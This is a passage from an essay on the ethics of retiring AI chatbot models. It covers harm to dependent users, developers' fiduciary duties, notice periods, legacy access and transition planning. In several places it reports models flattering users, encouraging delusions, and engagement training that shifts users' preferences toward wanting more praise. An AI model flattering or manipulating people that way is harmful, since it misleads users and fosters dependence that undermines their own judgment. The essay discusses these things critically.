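Some philosophers define harm without comparing a person's condition to a baseline. Rabenberg's *Harm* describes Seana Shiffrin's view that a harm is a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. If Dana wants to start work and can't, she is in such a condition whatever we compare it with. But Lee might be too if he badly wants the old model's agreement, even though losing it has helped him. This makes Shiffrin's view less useful than the counterfactual one for judging updates.

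The third premise is therefore true if people like Dana exist. Researchers have documented grief that shows some users suffered a real loss, but nobody has yet measured a lasting decline like hers.

### Taking help away

A provider might say that it did not harm Dana, because it gave her something useful and then stopped, and nobody would accuse it of harming her if it had never offered a chatbot. Philosophers have studied this kind of reply closely, because many people think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

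The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two cases that seem to call for different answers. In one, a firefighter places a net under a person who has jumped from a burning building, and the person's enemy pulls it away. The enemy seems to do harm. In the other, a doctor unplugs a patient from a respirator to save five others who need it, and seems only to allow the patient's death.

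McMahan tried to explain the difference in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*. By his test, as the encyclopedia reports it, a person who removes a protection merely allows harm only if they provided the protection and it either needs more from them to keep going or has not yet taken effect. The enemy fails this test because the firefighter provided the net.

A provider that retires a chatbot passes this test, because it supplied the chatbot and has to keep paying for the computers that run it. The provider would fail the test if it deleted a copy already running on the user's own computer.

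Other philosophers disagree about how to classify such cases. Some treat every removal of a protection as doing harm, and others treat every removal as allowing harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put removals in a separate category. They hold that we can expect people to sacrifice more to avoid removing a protection than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm.

The comparison with the respirator also depends on the danger having existed before the help. That is true for someone who has always found it hard to start tasks, but less true for someone who used to call friends when upset and lost touch with them because the chatbot was easier. If the provider encouraged this, it helped create the danger. And if an update makes the model needlessly harsh with an anxious person, the provider has exposed them to something harmful as well as withdrawing help.

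Someone who only allows harm can still act very wrongly. The encyclopedia's example is parents who fail to feed their children, which is appalling because parents owe their children food. So to judge a provider, we need to know whether it owes its users anything.

### Why developers might owe these users something

A café that closes may leave its regulars lonelier, but it hasn't wronged them. If a chatbot provider owes its users more than a café owes its regulars, there must be a relevant difference between the two.

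In the paper on companions, Lange argues that the difference is induced reliance. A financial adviser who spends months encouraging a client to confide in her and count on her support cannot later say that she never promised anything and that the client chose to trust her. If she was following her firm's script for building trust, the firm has obligations too, because it designed the script, knew what it would do and profited from it. Companion providers are in the firm's position, since they give their products memory and warmth knowing that people will come to rely on them. Lange adds that terms of service do not cancel the obligation, because the reliance comes from the conversations.

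This argument fits companion apps better than everyday tools. Lange says that a person who depends on office software may be disappointed when it fails, but the maker has not wronged them, because they never expected it to be committed to them. Someone who needs a chatbot to answer their email may be in a similar position. They could lose more than a user who is fond of a companion but copes without it, yet under this argument their claim to have been wronged is weaker.

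Lange's other paper covers them better. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has discretion over another person's important interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Lange argues that a developer can become a fiduciary because it controls an assistant that users come to rely on, and they can't check the developer's decisions or protect themselves against them. The developer must also have undertaken to act for the user, which Lange thinks it does by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned for them. The argument can apply to a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and given custom instructions and personal information.

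Lange derives several duties from this. Candor requires a developer to announce important changes in advance, explain them, and give users time to decide what to do. Good faith requires it to respect users' reasonable expectations. Care requires it to look for harm it could detect, such as delusions that build up over months of conversation. By the same reasoning, a provider should try to find out who depends on a model before retiring it. Lange acknowledges that a developer must observe users more closely to detect such harm, which gives it more power over them.

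Whether a friendly manner amounts to an undertaking is debatable, since shop assistants are friendly too. But users are vulnerable whether or not we call the developer a fiduciary. Wu notes that large organizations can often protect themselves against a model change with contracts and technical resources, which individuals usually lack. A person who moves to another service still loses what they had built up on the old one.

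Users also cannot hold the provider to account in the conversation. Lange compares them to Roxane in *Cyrano de Bergerac*, whose suitor repeats words that Cyrano gives him. If she challenged the suitor about those words, she would be challenging someone who did not write them. Likewise, a user who asks a companion why it has turned cold is not addressing the people who changed it.

Users' legitimate expectations support a more limited duty to warn them before retiring a model and help them switch. Nobody could reasonably have expected GPT-4o to be permanent, because OpenAI had tied its future to how many people used it. But Altman had promised ample notice, so paying users could reasonably expect more than fifteen days. This duty is much easier to defend than a duty to keep a model forever, which Lange does not argue for.

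Many people who campaigned for GPT-4o wanted more than the model itself. Wu found explicit demands in 27,560 posts. About 46% of these called on OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, 42% demanded continued access, 12% asked for a fairer transition, and 1% sought compensation or a similar remedy. Wu had not yet tested how reliably the software sorted these demands, so the percentages are approximate.

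### The case against a duty

The fact that a provider never promised permanence does not count against a duty to give notice. Other objections are more serious.

The old model may be dangerous. A developer cannot be obliged to keep providing Lee with a chatbot that is making him ill, even if he asks for it. Lange accepts that developers may change a model without users' authorization to comply with the law, prevent abuse or protect children and other people. But safety must be the real reason, and developers should still tell users what has changed.

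Other users also have claims on the provider. The computers and staff that keep an old model running for a small group could instead improve the service for everyone else. Fiduciary theory offers little help when an update helps most users and harms a few, because the developer is supposed to serve both groups and their interests conflict. Lange leaves such conflicts for later work, which is a serious gap because the whole argument about dependent users concerns one.

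The old model may also have created the preference for keeping it. Lange cites research showing that training a system to maximize engagement gives it an incentive to shift people's preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. After two years of constant praise, a person may want praise more than they used to, which would make their wish to keep the model weaker evidence of what is good for them.

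But this is a weak excuse for the provider. If its product made people need praise, the provider has a greater duty to help them stop needing it. The objection also does not apply to needs unrelated to the chatbot, such as a blind person's need for text that a screen reader can read clearly.

### Autonomy and paternalism

Lange describes a developer that decides its assistant would serve users better by pushing back on their requests more often. The developer expects engagement to fall but makes the change anyway, announcing it in advance and explaining that it is for users' own good. Some users find that the update overrides instructions they had set up.

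Lange argues that the developer has wronged these users even if it is right about what is good for them, because they signed up for an assistant, not for the company's idea of how they should use one. Lange compares the developer to a trustee who invests competently but lets her own ideology guide her choices. Lai found a similar view among some GPT-4o users, whose posts treated the choice of model as a matter of principle rather than convenience.

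This argument would go too far if it ruled out training a model to be less sycophantic. Lange also says that flattery breaches the duty of candor, and a developer should not need users' permission to stop breaching a duty it owes them. The two positions are compatible if we distinguish what a chatbot tells people from what it helps them do. A developer may stop a model from calling a weak business plan strong, but has much less right to make the model keep arguing with a user who has heard the risks and still wants help.

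Respect for autonomy can also count against the old model. According to *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025), it involves giving users meaningful control over how deep and intense their interactions with an AI become, and not encouraging excessive dependence. A user who hears only agreement also has less information for making their own decisions. Some people can manage this themselves, however. Two participants in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* called AI companions "yes men" and said they had to ask explicitly for constructive criticism.

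Keeping an old model can also be paternalistic. A provider that reserved a flattering version for disabled or lonely people because it thought they could not cope with an honest one would be deciding for them that they were better off knowing less.

A company that withdraws a model to save money isn't being paternalistic, because it isn't claiming to know what is good for its users. OpenAI's routing of emotional messages away from GPT-4o was closer to paternalism, because it overrode people's choice of model for their own safety. Paternalism is easier to justify when someone in acute distress cannot judge the risk than when an adult is merely sad.

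### Discontinuation as dispossession

Luo and Chen Ying Claude make a bolder claim in *Deprecation as dispossession* (2026). According to Wu, they see discontinuing an AI model as a form of dispossession that can disrupt people's relationships with AI and their established ways of using it. They argue that existing legal and ethical frameworks do not adequately address these losses.

Learning how to work with a particular model takes effort, and retiring the model can make that effort worthless. The term "dispossession" describes this loss, which talk of upgrades leaves out. Some of the users Lai studied described losing GPT-4o in this way.

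But dispossessing someone usually means taking away something they have a right to. Users do not own a provider's model, and the pain of losing it does not give them a right to it. They have a better claim to what they put into it, such as their conversations and instructions. If they did have a right to the model, retiring it would be much harder to justify, because several philosophers think that the wrongness of withdrawing help depends partly on who is entitled to what is withdrawn.

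Users are more like tenants than owners. Tenants cannot insist on staying forever, but in many countries landlords must give them notice, because people arrange their lives around a home even if they do not own it.

### An aide who turns honest overnight

For three years, an aide has helped a man with severe anxiety get ready for work. Every morning he shows her the letters he plans to send, and she tells him they are excellent. Many of them are not, but her praise gets him to work. One Monday, without warning, she tells him that his letter is muddled and will annoy the reader. She is right, but he stays home that day and the next.

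She is a better aide now that she is honest, and the man had no right to more false praise. But he can fairly complain about the three years she gave it, as well as the Monday she stopped. She taught him to depend on it and then took it away without considering how it had been helping him. She owed him an explanation and help in finding another way to get out of the door.

How gently she should have done this depends on the circumstances. If he would have lost his job over the letter, she had to tell him at once, though she could still have been kind about it. If her agency had instead sent an honest replacement, the new aide would have had nothing to apologize for, but the agency would have owed him an apology if it had trained the first aide to flatter him.

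A developer is in the agency's position because it is responsible for both the old model and the new one. But the aide had only one client and could have taken several weeks to change how she spoke to him. If a developer waits for its most dependent users to adjust, many other people keep using the flattering model, and some of them may be about to act on its praise.

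## Ways to improve a model while keeping what users rely on

A provider that wants to replace an unsafe or outdated model can leave the old version available for a while, give the new version some of the old one's manner, or prepare people for the switch. These options preserve different things, and the evidence for most of them is thin.

| Option | What it can preserve | Main cost or risk | Evidence |
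|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy access | The whole interaction pattern, for a time | Running an extra model, with its faults | Experiments in which users read about changes |
| Fixed version | The model, without the app's memory and instructions | Technical skill and money | Almost none on dependent users |
| Style settings | Tone, length and format | Users must be able to describe what they need | Tests of models, without human raters |
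| Advance notice | Time to prepare | Longer use of an unsafe model | One small experiment |
| Gradual change | A chance to relearn in small steps | Running two models, or a change that users don't notice | Proposals |
| Export of history | Past conversations and instructions | Little, apart from privacy risks | Indirect |
| Explained handover | An understanding of what has changed | Staff time | Advice from therapy |
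| Tests with dependent users | Whatever the tests show that people need | Recruitment and delay | Indirect |

### Keeping the old version available

Legacy access preserves everything about the old version, including its faults, so it suits someone who needs that version's short, plain replies much better than someone whose delusions that version encourages. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* lists the burdens each extra model places on a provider, including user support, evaluation, safety monitoring and a more cluttered menu.

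OpenAI varies how much notice it gives before retiring a ChatGPT model. It allowed only 15 days for GPT-4o, then gave paying users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 on May 28, 2026, and 90 days for o3, a reasoning model. It also promised Plus and Pro subscribers 90 days of access to GPT-5.2 Thinking after the launch of GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. Schools and large companies can turn on some older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

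OpenAI made the switch to GPT-6 in autumn 2026 less disruptive by keeping every older model that users could select. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that people who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol by name kept it, while people who had chosen "Latest" moved to GPT-6. This is a good design because people who want stability only have to choose a model once, and everyone else gets improvements automatically. But users on the Free and Go plans get GPT-5.6 Luna and can't choose another model, so anyone who depends on consistent behavior has to pay for it. Even subscribers may get replies from a different model after they reach a usage limit.

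Developers who use the API get more protection. OpenAI promises them at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models and three months for specialized variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act faster. Preview models may disappear after about two weeks. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for the last dated versions of GPT-4o, and did not explain the difference. On the OpenAI community forum, one developer complained of a lack of "required notice" for the GPT-4o shutdown. Another asked OpenAI to keep two older text-to-speech models because "familiar voices matter".

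A model whose weights anyone can download lasts longer than any of these, because no company can retire a copy that runs on the user's own computer. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025. But the user needs suitable hardware and some technical skill, and the developer can't correct that copy if the model turns out to respond badly to people in crisis.

### Carrying the old manner onto a new model

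A provider can often keep what people need without keeping the old model. Developers can probably remove much of a model's sycophancy while keeping most of its warmth, and a more accurate answer doesn't have to be longer. ChatGPT already lets users choose a base style, such as "Friendly", and adjust warmth, enthusiasm and use of emoji.

Such settings are useful only if the new model follows them fully. GPT-6 can mix text with pictures and interactive elements, and users can turn off "Layout and visuals", but OpenAI warns that some visual elements may still appear and that the setting does not restore a text-only mode. Turning it off may be enough for users who find the new layout distracting, but not for those who depend on plain text.

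Written instructions can change more than a model's tone. In *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, Gupta and Buryi (2026) put 24 questions to one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model. They wrote profiles of four imaginary users with autism, ADHD, dyslexia, or both autism and ADHD. Each model answered with no system prompt, with a user's profile, and with the profile plus four instructions, which produced 576 replies.

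The instructions told the model to use headings and lists, break tasks into steps, acknowledge the user's experience before giving advice, and never advise the user to mask. With the profile and instructions, replies were 22% longer on average. They had about two more headings each, 12.6 more words per step, and fewer hedging words such as "maybe". The profile alone produced a large share of the changes in structure.

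Gupta and Buryi conclude, correctly, that the models reorganized their replies rather than just changing the tone. But the instructions had asked for headings and steps, so the result mostly shows that the models followed instructions. That is still good news for someone trying to recover a familiar format by asking for it.

The profile alone did not stop the models from encouraging people to mask. AI judges scored this tendency from 0 to 4:

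| | No system prompt | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI model | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

One user, whose boss kept telling them to "read the room", asked how to force themselves to act more normal. Both models gave practical tips when they had no system prompt, but with the instructions they questioned the goal and offered ways to work out what the boss meant. Many autistic people would prefer the second answer. But someone who has decided to practice small talk for a job interview might find it overbearing, so providers should let people choose such instructions instead of applying them to everyone with a diagnosis.

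No neurodivergent person rated the replies, so the study can't show whether they were more useful. A reply that is 22% longer could be worse for someone who struggles to read it. Gupta and Buryi also did not compare an old version of a model with its successor. The closest evidence is that the two models changed in the same direction, though one changed up to twice as much as the other. A person who copies their instructions to a new version can therefore expect roughly the right format, but may have to adjust the wording.

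When users can't describe what they rely on, a developer could train the new model on examples of the old one's replies, after correcting the errors and removing the flattery. With OpenAI's models, this option will soon depend largely on OpenAI. Its self-serve service will stop accepting new training jobs from outside developers on January 6, 2027, and copies that customers have already trained will shut down along with the models they came from.

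### Warning people before a change

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *No Time to Say Goodbye*, tested whether a warning makes the end of an interaction easier. They had 26 people interact with an AI companion, then ended the interaction either suddenly or after a warning. People who were warned felt less loss, and the difference was largest for sadness. The warning explained about a quarter of the variation in loss that remained after a statistical adjustment (p = 0.011).

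People who felt a strong one-sided bond with the companion suffered most from the sudden ending and benefited most from the warning. The warning reduced their sense of loss by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for the others. The researchers found no short-term commercial drawback to giving notice.

These are large effects, but small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. If the researchers divided people evenly by condition and by strength of bond, each group had only six or seven members. Losing a companion introduced for an experiment is also very different from losing one after two years of daily conversations. The study somewhat supports warning people, but does not show whether six months' notice is better than fifteen days'.

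Companies gave users adequate information beforehand in only ten of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues studied. They did so for five of the 11 withdrawals but for none of the five restrictions on what people could talk about. Users of the companion app Chai first learned of some new limits in the middle of a chat, and explanations came later, for example in Reddit comments.

Distress may also build up gradually when people have had no warning. After poorly communicated disruptions, the odds of a post expressing depression rose by 1.4% a day relative to other disruptions. That would add up to about 20% over two weeks, although the interval for this estimate includes zero.

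Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, distinguish between whether a company planned a change and whether it told users, two questions that companies can confuse. A bankrupt company may have no time to warn users, but a company installing a planned safety update does. The paper calls installing such an update without telling users "silent discontinuation".

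### How long a safer model should wait

Giving users notice before replacing a model can cause harm if the old model is dangerous, because people keep using it while they prepare. That harm has to be weighed against the harm of replacing the model without warning.

Suppose 1,000 people depend on a chatbot. The old model leads to 10 crises a month among them and the new one would lead to 4. Switching abruptly would cause 15 extra crises, once. The new model would prevent 6 crises a month, so after 15/6 = 2.5 months it would have prevented as many crises as the abrupt switch caused.

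Now suppose that preparing people would halve the harm of switching, from 15 crises to 7.5. Each month of delay costs 6 crises, so the preparation is worth a delay of at most 7.5/6 = 1.25 months, or a little over five weeks. In general, the longest worthwhile delay is

rs / (a − b)

where a and b are the monthly crises under the old and new models, s is the number an abrupt switch would cause, and r is the share of those that preparation would prevent.

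The answer depends heavily on how dangerous the old model is. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

| Crises a month, old model | Crises a month, new model | Abrupt switch pays for itself after | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 4 | 0.5 months | about a week |
| 10 | 4 | 2.5 months | 1.25 months |
| 5 | 4 | 15 months | 7.5 months |
| 4 | 4 | never | no limit |

In the last row, the old model is no more dangerous than the new one, so waiting causes no additional crises. The provider may still want to save money or computing power, but it can't use safety to justify a short deadline.

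The calculation assumes that everyone stays on the old model during the delay. A provider could instead offer both models at once. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people switch immediately without difficulty, and all 15 of the crises that an abrupt switch would cause are among the 400 who stay. If those 400 are otherwise typical, each month of delay leads to only 2.4 crises, so the provider can wait up to 7.5/2.4 = 3.1 months. But if the 400 also include everyone the old model is harming, the limit is again 1.25 months. The provider therefore needs to know why people are staying.

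If the new model would also prevent 6 crises a month among people who don't depend on the chatbot, the original limit falls by half, to about 19 days. The provider could avoid much of the conflict between the two groups' interests by moving those people to the new model first.

Frequent changes can cancel out a gain in safety. Suppose the provider switches everyone abruptly every two months, and each new version is as safe as the last. Ordinary use would then lead to 4 crises a month and the switches to 7.5, for a total of 11.5, compared with 10 under the old model. If preparation halved the harm from switching, the total would be 7.75. A provider that updates often therefore has more to gain from making each update easy.

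### Gradual change and an explained handover

Changing a model's behavior in small steps can make it easier to predict. In the earlier example, a chatbot went suddenly from offering comfort before advice 80% of the time to doing so 5% of the time, which added 0.75² = 0.5625 to the user's forecast error. If the developer makes the same change in five equal steps, and the user relearns the pattern after each one, each step adds 0.15² = 0.0225. The total is 0.1125, a fifth of the error added by the sudden change.

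Changing a chatbot in small steps works only if users notice each step and have time to adjust. It doesn't help someone who needs the comfort that the changes remove, because they still lose it in the end. If the company doesn't announce the steps, users may feel for months that the chatbot is slightly wrong without knowing why.

Kelly and colleagues propose tapering, in which a mental health chatbot gradually reduces its support before it closes. They recommend a longer taper and an earlier referral to human help for people at high risk, such as those with severe depression or a recent crisis. When there is no time to taper, they propose that the chatbot acknowledge that the person relied on it, explain why it is closing, review their progress and help them plan how to cope. They base these proposals largely on how therapists end treatment, but note that therapists can negotiate an ending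 with a client, while a company usually imposes one. They also argue that some form of continued access may be better than even a well-planned ending.

A model change is less final for a ChatGPT user, but more confusing. Poonsiriwong and colleagues apply the psychological idea of ambiguous loss, in which a person can't tell whether someone is gone. The old chats are there and something still replies, but the relationship feels different. Other people may also mock the user's grief, which can make it harder to get over.

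The provider can remove some of this ambiguity by clearly explaining which model has gone, what the new one will do differently and which behaviors it will keep. The new model could then ask the user what had been helpful before, as therapists advise doing when taking over someone else's client. For example, it might learn that the user wants one question at a time and no advice until they ask for it.

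Poonsiriwong and colleagues also propose that a companion chatbot invite users to consider ending the relationship when the users show signs of growth, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety. Some lonely people might welcome this, but it would make little sense for someone who uses a chatbot to manage a permanent disability. A company about to close a product could also use it to present a business decision as the user's recovery.

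### Taking the history along

Letting users export their conversations is one of the easiest ways to help them. When the company Inflection turned from its Pi chatbot toward products for businesses, it gave users tools to save their conversation history. Chai, by contrast, ran an experiment that limited visible history to the last 14 days. Users objected because rereading and resuming old conversations was part of how they used the app.

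Because Do and colleagues counted exports together with other kinds of help, their finding on missing support can't show what an export achieves by itself.

A record of past chats probably preserves what the user told the chatbot better than how the chatbot behaved. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, suggests that people recognize a familiar AI by its appearance and voice, its usual manner, and its history and role in their lives. A change in one of these might matter less if the others stay the same, or if the user helped make it. Ru has not tested the theory, which is mainly about robots, but cites an earlier experiment in which a shared memory was not enough for people to judge an AI in a new body to be the same one.

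When an app keeps old chats, users may not notice that the model has changed. OpenAI warns on a help page that replies may differ when people continue an old chat, but a label in the conversation where the model changed would reach more of those people.

Before a model is retired, a user could also pick a few good conversations from their history and give them to the new model as examples to imitate. This would help people who know a good reply when they see one but can't write instructions for it.

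### When the company itself closes

Some companies can't keep a service going or pay for a long transition. Moxie was a robot designed to help children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children, with social and emotional skills. Its maker, Embodied, shut down after a funding round collapsed. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* explains that Moxie relied on data centers for its main functions, so families who owned the robot still needed Embodied to pay for that computing.

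In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) analyzed Embodied's public messages and families' reactions online. They found that the company had missed important chances to prepare families for the robot's last conversations. Parents had to explain the shutdown, support their children through it and handle the technical problems. The researchers recommend that companies design the end of such a product as carefully as a child's first meeting with the robot. They did not test whether a better ending would have reduced the children's distress.

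Embodied did fairly well by Do and colleagues' standards. It announced the shutdown in advance and released OpenMoxie, which was meant to let a community of users keep the robot's basic functions working. The difficulties parents faced suggest that a company can give notice and technical help and still leave families with most of the work.

In *I don't Want You to Die* (2025), 72 people gave their views on keeping Moxie running. Support and opposition were nearly equal, and many people were unsure. Some supporters wanted developers to release a final version of the robot's software that would work indefinitely without the company, and one suggested a monthly fee to fund the service. A company has to plan for either option while it still has money and staff.

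### Testing with dependent users before release

OpenAI advises developers to run typical requests through the old and new models and compare the results before switching. A provider could do the same for people who depend on its chatbot, using conversations they have agreed to share. Do and colleagues also suggest rating a planned change on the four risks in their study, for instance by asking whether it removes something that sustains a relationship.

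Ordinary user tests will usually miss the few people who depend on a pattern that an update would remove. If one user in 1,000 depends on it, a random group of 100 testers has about a 90% chance of including no such user (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). Providers therefore have to look for these users, for example through disability organizations or by inviting people who have chosen an older model by name.

A small test can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. If 30 dependent users try the new version and none does worse, the share of all dependent users who would do worse could still be almost 10%. As in any test of dependence, testers should be able to switch back to the old version.

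The results would help a provider choose between the other options. If testers can't follow the new model's long replies, the provider can shorten them before release. If testers miss being told that every plan is brilliant, the provider should keep that change and focus on the handover. If some testers can no longer do their work and nobody can identify why, and the old version is reasonably safe, the provider has good reason to keep it available to them while it investigates.
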